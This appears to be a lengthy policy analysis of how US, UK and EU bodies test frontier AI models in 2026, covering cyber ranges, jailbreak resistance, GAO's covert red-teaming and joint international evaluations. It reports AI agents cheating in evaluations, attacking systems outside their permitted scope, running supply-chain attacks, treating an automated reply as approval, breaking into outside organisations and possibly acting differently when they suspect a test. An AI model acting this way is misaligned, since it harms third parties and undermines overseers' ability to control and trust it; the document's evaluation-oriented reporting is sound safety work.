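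The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had just seen the government restrict models without a licensing law. In early June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's top models, and Anthropic took them offline although it disputed the decision (Fortune, 2026). Someone at OpenAI probably had this in mind when the White House called. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor in August that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

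Axios' source gave a milder account, in which OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. According to the source, the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and would treat any model as capable the same way. The restriction also lasted only about two weeks. Even so, Thierer's description seems closer to what happened, because OpenAI kept its model from the general public until the government had finished with it.

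### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said on 3 August that they had met the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials briefed a larger group on 4 August, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies.

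The administration decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked the White House about this difference, an official replied that the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials at the August meeting did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have since been relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The public's knowledge of the contents therefore comes from unnamed people, at least some of whom were speaking from memory.

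Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. It describes a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but neither of those terms has a clear definition. Officials would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log everyone who does. The reviewers would come from various parts of the administration. At a briefing, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

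That last request involves a trade-off. A nearly finished model gives testers a more accurate picture, because late training can add capabilities and change how the model responds, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what they find. If testers discover a serious weakness in the fourth week of a 30-day review, the company has to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model it knows to be flawed, and none of the reported terms would require it to delay.

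Excluding open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters after release, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones. The administration may have decided that the framework couldn't reach the open models that worry it most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of two Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." A source in the same article said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't need. That reasoning doesn't apply to American developers of open models, who have as much reason as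 OpenAI to stay on good terms with Washington.

Companies were still asking basic questions in September, including how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models counted. One of Axios' sources said the government's definition of those models amounted to telling the industry, "you know what I mean". It was also unclear whether the "trusted partners" could include foreign governments. When Axios asked about this, the European Union declined to comment and the British government did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

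Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling", and others objected that it favours large companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that firms left out of the briefing will avoid a process they know too little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left and right that wants the text published, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

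The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and no public version appears to have followed by early December. The White House has not explained why. There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reasoning doesn't apply to the rules on storage, confidentiality and whom to call, which every developer needs and from which an attacker would learn little.

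The leading companies have taken part despite the secrecy. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability on its own scale. He stressed that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

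### Access in Britain and the European Union

UK AISI also depends on companies' agreement, but it has less leverage. Most of the models it wants to test come from American companies, which the British government can't put under US export controls, so a company that refused access would mainly risk its reputation. The institute instead encourages cooperation by offering the help of a large technical staff, whose findings developers can use to fix a model before launch. Altman named both the British and American institutes when he said that working closely with such bodies would become more important.

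David Sanger of The New York Times describes the British institute as "far larger and more powerful" than the American one in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026). But the British institute's power comes from its expertise and good relations, and a developer that stopped valuing either could withdraw access to its models without breaking British law.

Before the EU's AI Office demands a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. If that isn't enough, the Commission can send a formal request, and officials rather than the company then decide what they need to see. The process can end in a fine.

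These powers are less useful before a release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. This can happen during training, so European officials may learn early that a powerful model is coming. But the notification does not include a copy of the model, and the Act has no equivalent of the American 30-day window. A developer can also withhold a model from the European market. The AI Office, too, therefore needs developers' goodwill to get early access.

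The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to officials. The American framework has no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios. It isn't clear whether the Commission has yet used Article 92 to demand access to a model.

### Anthropic's pause in external testing

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July 2026 and later resumed them. OpenAI had recently confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic confirmed soon afterwards that its own models had broken into outside organisations three times.

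People who think voluntary access is fragile can point to this halt. Anthropic had worked with the US centre since 2024 and was among the companies most supportive of outside testing, yet it could stop a whole category of tests on its own, and American and British testers had no legal means of making it continue. The halt also came just after the incidents had made it more urgent for people outside the company to know how dangerous its models were.

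Anthropic had a good reason to pause testing. A cyber evaluation gives a model hacking tools and a target, and if the test environment isn't properly isolated, the model may attack a real company instead. A regulator with full legal powers might well have ordered the same pause. A legal right of access would have let officials decide when testing was safe enough to resume, or require that the tests run in a better-isolated government facility, but it wouldn't have removed the danger.

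The pause therefore shows that voluntary access can stop at short notice and that the developer decides when it starts again. It is poor evidence that companies will use this freedom to hide bad results, because Anthropic disclosed the breaches and restarted the tests. A better test of that would be a case where a developer withdrew a model from government testers just before a profitable launch. The public terms of the American agreements would allow this.

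### Private auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and does not specify what an auditor must test.

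The companies have since accepted some deadlines. They met members of the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will "aim" to meet by then to review compliance. The external audits had therefore barely begun, if at all, when the companies accepted these deadlines.

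The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) presents the Accord as a shift from government scrutiny in June to corporate "self-policing" in September, but the two schemes can coexist. An auditor under the Accord checks whether a company's controls work as intended, while government testers measure what the model can do. The auditor could confirm that a company ran its biology tests, recorded the results and acted on them without asking the model about pathogens.

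There are good arguments for giving private auditors a large role. National Law Review compares them to the outside auditors of banks and public companies, whose managers are not the only judges of whether their own controls work. It also argues that detailed government rules on AI could quickly become obsolete. An auditor inside a company could follow a model through months of training, whereas the June order gives officials at most 30 days. A government centre with $10 million a year could not watch six companies that closely. Sanger notes that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts who can raise the alarm if they see a problem, which the companies' 2023 pledges to President Biden did not include.

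The centre already relies on private help. The data company Scale AI has written a set of 600 chemistry questions in partnership with it. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that governments need tests the models have never seen, because models learn the widely distributed ones.

The main argument against relying on the auditors is that the companies will hire them. Sanger traces the idea of embedded experts to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but those inspectors work for the agency, not the plant's owner. An AI auditor who is too strict may lose the contract, and without common standards a company can look for one who asks easier questions. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, told Sanger that voluntary promises were known even then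 to be insufficient. The companies' own monitoring failed repeatedly in the summer of 2026, and most of the failures were discovered afterwards.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a compromise for the testing under the June order. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would act as outside assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time, which is a problem if the whole review has to fit into 30 days.

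Even a strict private auditor would leave several jobs to government testers. Most auditors have no access to classified information about weapons. An auditor who works for one company can't easily compare its models with its competitors' and has no reason to test a Chinese model. The Accord also doesn't cover companies that haven't signed it, such as Microsoft, which has an agreement with the US centre.

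Government testers could do these jobs better if they saw the auditors' findings, which might show which controls had failed. Those findings go to a committee of the company's board under the Accord, and no federal agency has a right to read them.

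## What the US and UK institutes test and what they have found

Most of what the public knows about how American models do in government tests comes from Britain. A June 2026 list of CAISI's publications on NIST's website includes only two reports devoted to testing American models, both written with UK AISI and published in 2024. UK AISI often publishes a test's number of attempts, computing budget and weaknesses along with the score.

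Both institutes test models for hacking skill and for chemical and biological capabilities. UK AISI also publishes tests of safeguards and of behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. In October 2024 UK AISI said that it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

### Short hacking tasks and the time horizon

UK AISI's simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website, and the model has to exploit the weakness to get it. Grading is easy because the model either returns the right text or doesn't. The institute sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert", which might suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, to "expert". In a July 2026 comparison UK AISI used 70 tasks and gave each model five attempts at each, with a limit of 2.5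 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

By late 2025, models could solve about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

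The institute also uses short tasks like these to measure how fast models are improving. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate how long the others would take. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. That is how long a human expert would need, though the model may be faster or slower.

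In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024, which means almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they are the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

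The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's results on software tasks give a similar 4.2 months. But only six tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so the suite can't show whether their horizons are closer to 15 hours or 50.

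The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes these results harder to interpret. UK AISI deliberately keeps the limit low because without it the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. But UK AISI later found that raising such limits changes both how capable each model looks and how fast the frontier appears to move. The doubling times are good evidence that these skills grew quickly up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do with a current model.

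### Attacking a whole network

Real intruders often spend days moving from one machine to the next. UK AISI tests whether AI agents can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. It records whether the agent finishes and how many steps it completes within 100 million tokens.

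In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office network, so the result is little evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment.

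Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network because nobody defends them, the agent starts with network access, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

### How much ten attempts can show

It is tempting to read 6 of 10 as twice as good as 3 of 10. With so few attempts, though, luck matters a lot. One common way to calculate the margin of error is the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simpler textbook formula. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

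(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 of 10 this gives about 11% to 60%, and for 6 of 10 about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both checkpoints could have the same true success rate. A direct comparison gives a similar answer. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but ten attempts each are too few to establish it.

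The same caution applies to the first success in April. Opus 4.6 finished in none of its 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 0% to 28% that also overlaps with Mythos Preview's. The average number of steps completed is more useful here because it scores each attempt out of 32 rather than as a pass or fail.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 scores about as well on several tests of hacking skill. On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 succeeded in as many attempts as the older Mythos checkpoint and three fewer than the newer one, but neither result settles the matter. A tester would need about 42 attempts with each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

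Comparing scores between institutes is harder still. If a British team gives an agent 100 million tokens and an American team gives the same agent 10 million, the British score will probably be higher. Differences in the tasks and in the software around the model have similar effects. More attempts would narrow each institute's margin of error but would not remove these effects.

### Zero Energy

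UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route deliberately planted for the attacker to find. It has separate sections for general business, network management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research section.

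Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the test's design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

The institute announced on 1 December that two models had solved its hardened cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. A dozen attempts are enough when the results are this lopsided, because even the low end of the Wilson interval for the success rate is about 75%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).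 At that price, 42 attempts would cost about $7,000, so the price of running a model is probably not why these samples are small.

| Range | Model | Solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
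| The Last Ones (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The test had a serious flaw. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes UK AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore measured what the models could do once they were partly inside, which makes it hard to tell how wrong the institute's prediction was. UK AISI plans to fix the error and to test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

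Zero Energy also had no security team and no cloud services. One of Windows' protections was off, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers versions of the models that had their cyber safeguards disabled, unlike the public versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

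The results are stronger evidence of a jump between models than of anything about real companies, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. UK AISI also noticed that the new models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

### Chemistry and biology

A model can answer many biology questions correctly without being much help to someone working in a laboratory, so UK AISI tests knowledge and practical help separately. It tests knowledge by asking scientific questions and comparing the model's answers with experts' answers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, some of which outperformed PhD-level researchers in tests of scientific knowledge.

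Practical help is harder to measure. Testers call it uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than similar people do without it. In one UK AISI study, non-experts with access to AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. UK AISI also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help.

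The internet group makes the result informative because it rules out the possibility that people could have found everything with a search engine. But the ratio alone doesn't show the absolute rates. Increases from 2% to 10% and from 16% to 80% are both fivefold, though the second should worry a government far more. Someone with a feasible protocol would also still have substantial work to do to produce a virus. Studies like this need volunteers, laboratories and time, so the models they cover are often out of date when the results appear.

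Two UK AISI studies from October 2026 examined ways to limit the danger from biological AI models. One tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting the original tools to vetted scientists offers less protection. The other studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous data before training. Removing the data limited the models' dangerous capabilities with little harm to their other capabilities, but later fine-tuning could restore the dangerous ones.

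### Attacks on safeguards

UK AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, so it would no longer learn anything from a pass-or-fail result. Instead, it records how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Over several generations of models, that time rose from minutes to several hours. This is progress, but a few hours of expert work is not much of an obstacle for a hostile government.

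The number also depends on who is attacking and what tools they use. In February 2026 the institute described an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. A safeguard that holds for six hours against a person typing prompts may fail much sooner against software. Figures from different years are therefore comparable only if the attackers' tools stay the same.

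### Loss of control

UK AISI's tests for loss of control cover what a model could do without permission and what it tends to do when it has the chance. Its RepliBench benchmark, from 2025, tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Another benchmark, released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can break out of the isolated environment it runs in. In April the institute also published work on whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. Tendencies like this have no set marker that a test can check for automatically, so testers have to read transcripts of what the agent wrote and did.

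In December 2025, the *Trends Report* was fairly reassuring on this point. UK AISI had found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but only in controlled experiments, and no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour of this kind.

By July 2026 the institute had found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as pursuing the task's goal through actions that are outside the permitted scope or explicitly banned. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

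Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during one of its own tests. The agents were supposed to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. UK AISI had told them which systems were out of scope, but had also given them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI attributes only two of the 19 events to its model. UK AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" when it disclosed the incident in August. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

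UK AISI also has a new test, based on past incidents, that checks whether a model repeats known misbehaviour in a simulation. On 28 September it published results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with the cyber safeguards off. The model was assigned a security test, and UK AISI counted how often it went beyond the permitted targets and completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

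Unclear instructions explain only part of this. When UK AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-6 Astra attacked the most of the three models, even though asking a human is usually a good sign in an agent.

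UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack because it thinks no one can get hurt, or behave unusually well because it thinks someone is watching. Such suspicion is plausible, since UK AISI reported in April that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name. Simulation awareness could also affect the ranking of the three models if newer models are better at spotting a simulation. UK AISI concluded that it was "possible" GPT-6 Astra would also attack outside a simulation, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

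A test built from past incidents also can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. The institute acknowledged this and called it an urgent open question.

On 12 October UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices the institute thinks AI companies most urgently need and how it will help develop them. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the document as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. The timing makes sense, since several of the summer's worst incidents happened during companies' internal work, before any government tester would have received the finished model. The guidance is voluntary. On 1 October the institute had published an update on the security of its own evaluations and the work it still had to do on them.

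### What the US government has published on American models

The two joint reports from 2024 cover OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rest of the June 2026 list is mostly guidance on testing methods, agreements with other organisations and evaluations of Chinese models.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of CAISI's work on an American product. In July 2025, CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's specialists found two previously unknown security weaknesses that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the weaknesses with a way of misleading the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

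This was skilled work, and it suggests that the centre can find serious problems despite its small budget. But the public learned about it from an OpenAI post promoting the company's partnerships with governments, and a company has much less reason to publicise a weakness it can't fix.

Other federal offices have also tested American models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, was testing leading models for resistance to attacks and a tendency to produce hate speech. It ran a model without standing instructions, with ordinary ones and then with hostile ones, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models*. A safety board uses the results to decide which models agencies may use. CAISI has since agreed to help GSA with evaluations for federal purchases. In October 2024 around 40 researchers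 attacked several systems, including Meta's Llama, in an exercise NIST helped organise. The report on the exercise never came out, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

A newer NIST project could produce more regular results. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that on 27 July 2026 NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that is meant to provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If NIST keeps the data away from developers, a model can't have learned the answers in training. But outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes or judge whether they measure anything important.

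### The covert tests by Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested American models without telling their developers. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to study how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO ran the tests in spring 2026 and released its report on 18 November.

GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were widely used. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the power grid, according to MeriTalk. All four resisted somewhat, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account. The investigators got past this resistance each time and obtained usable information in under 12 hours. They then checked the plans through research, site visits and talks with experts, and judged them largely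 viable, though the plans contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a date when the expected event wasn't taking place.

GAO withheld the prompts, the methods and the name of the platform behind each result. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh, who said the results were evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies" running them.

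GAO itself accepted several limits on what the tests can show:

- They covered the versions available in spring 2026.
- There was one test per platform, which is too few for statistical significance.
- The platforms had different scenarios, so nobody can rank them by the results.
- The time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.
- GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether an attack would succeed, and it didn't test every instruction.

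Anthropic raised the most important objection, that the tests didn't show whether AI helped more than an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring a gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. UK AISI's virus study had such a comparison, which makes it stronger evidence of uplift even though it covered a different danger. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from what investigators added.

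According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, OpenAI also replied that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT. When the company sent GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses, it got more refusals and safer answers. Even setting aside that OpenAI ran the test itself, it is weaker than it sounds, because an investigator who gets a refusal changes the next request, and a replay can't do that.

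Despite these limits, GAO's tests are good evidence that the safeguards on four public products did not stop a persistent user in spring 2026. They also have an advantage over most tests by CAISI and UK AISI, which rely on the developer's cooperation. The companies didn't know about GAO's tests, so they couldn't prepare, and the investigators used the same products as the public.

### What an outsider can learn from each government

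Readers of UK AISI's reports can often check its reasoning. For example, they can calculate the intervals above using only the numbers of attempts and successes that the institute published. UK AISI has also released much of its software, including Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations. In June 2026 it added a playbook to help other organisations build their own evaluation platforms. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists transparency and public understanding among the British government's reasons for publishing the *Trends Report*.

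Outsiders still can't repeat the most important tests, because developers don't give the public access to models without safeguards. Outsiders also tend to learn the results late. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and OpenAI released it in mid-November, but the Zero Energy results came out on 1 December. A company deciding in November whether its defences were good enough wouldn't have had those results.

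Outsiders can learn from the US government how to run a test and, since November, that auditors got past the safeguards of four popular products. They will find it much harder to learn how dangerous CAISI considers a particular American model. For example, there appears to be no public report on what the centre found when it tested GPT-5.6 before the model's delayed release in July.

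## Joint tests run by several governments

When only one institute tests a model, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the tester. A second institute that runs the same test on the same model can help separate the two. Governments have tried this since 2024, first between the United States and the United Kingdom and then through the Network.

In a full joint test, the partners first agree on tasks, which usually come from public benchmarks because every partner can see and run those. Testing in several languages also requires translating the tasks, and a literal translation may not be enough. In one exercise, Kenya contributed fraud tasks that mentioned the mobile-money service M-Pesa, and the Hindi translators changed it to Airtel Money so that the tasks would make sense in India. The partners then fix the settings, such as the wording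 of the instructions, the token limit and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Either each partner runs the test separately or one runs it for everybody. After grading, they compare scores and read each other's code and transcripts to find out why any scores differ.

### The American–British tests of 2024

The first American–British test didn't follow this procedure. The two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results*, 2024). They did so before Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and published the results four weeks later. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, but the institutes published only the American results for biology. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes an appendix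 on the grading model that the American institute developed for its own safeguard tests.

The two institutes shared a model, their findings and a report, while each used its own tests. This is a sensible way for two small teams to test more than either could alone, but it does little to show whether they would have given the model the same score on the same task.

The two institutes next tested a version of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024, according to US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and UK AISI dates the joint report to 18 December. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but wrote that they were "not included in this report". Both tests took place before release, but the results became public only afterwards.

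### Separate work with the same companies

The o1 report appears to be the last that the two institutes published together on an unreleased model, though both kept working with the same developers. In 2025, under separate agreements with each institute, Anthropic gave them several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to spot and block jailbreaks, to test on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institutes found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and the company used the findings to strengthen its filters.

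The best-documented results for OpenAI's models, such as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent and UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, also each come from a single institute. The two institutes may still compare results privately under their memorandum.

A joint test before release also requires the developer to give both institutes access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The decision reportedly caused concern in the British government. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, so British access to unreleased American models now varies by company and by model.

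### The pilot: three institutes and one model

The Network's first exercise came closer to a full joint test. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer, and MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the purpose was to learn how to test together.

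On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The Singaporean team still measured a score of 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the American team and 94.8% for the British team.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so a score *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,319). That is about 0.8 percentage points for Singapore's score and 0.5 for the American one. The scores differed by 6.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1 point.

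The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their programs extracted the final answer from its text in different ways. A correct solution can be marked wrong because the model runs out of tokens before it gives the result, or because it writes "$18.00" when the program accepts only "18".

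After the teams aligned these details, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 points, or about 83 problems, to 96.2%. The remaining 0.2-point gap between Singapore and the United States is well within what chance could produce. Britain's score was still 1.6 points below that of the United States, about two standard errors of the difference, so that gap may be real. The British team seems to have used different solved examples, which could explain it.

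The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger and had a different cause. The teams used the F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. The British figure might matter most to a buyer who plans to use plain instructions, while the American one is more useful to someone who wants to know the model's best performance. No team had made a mistake, and the institutes decided that reporting the range was more informative than choosing a single score.

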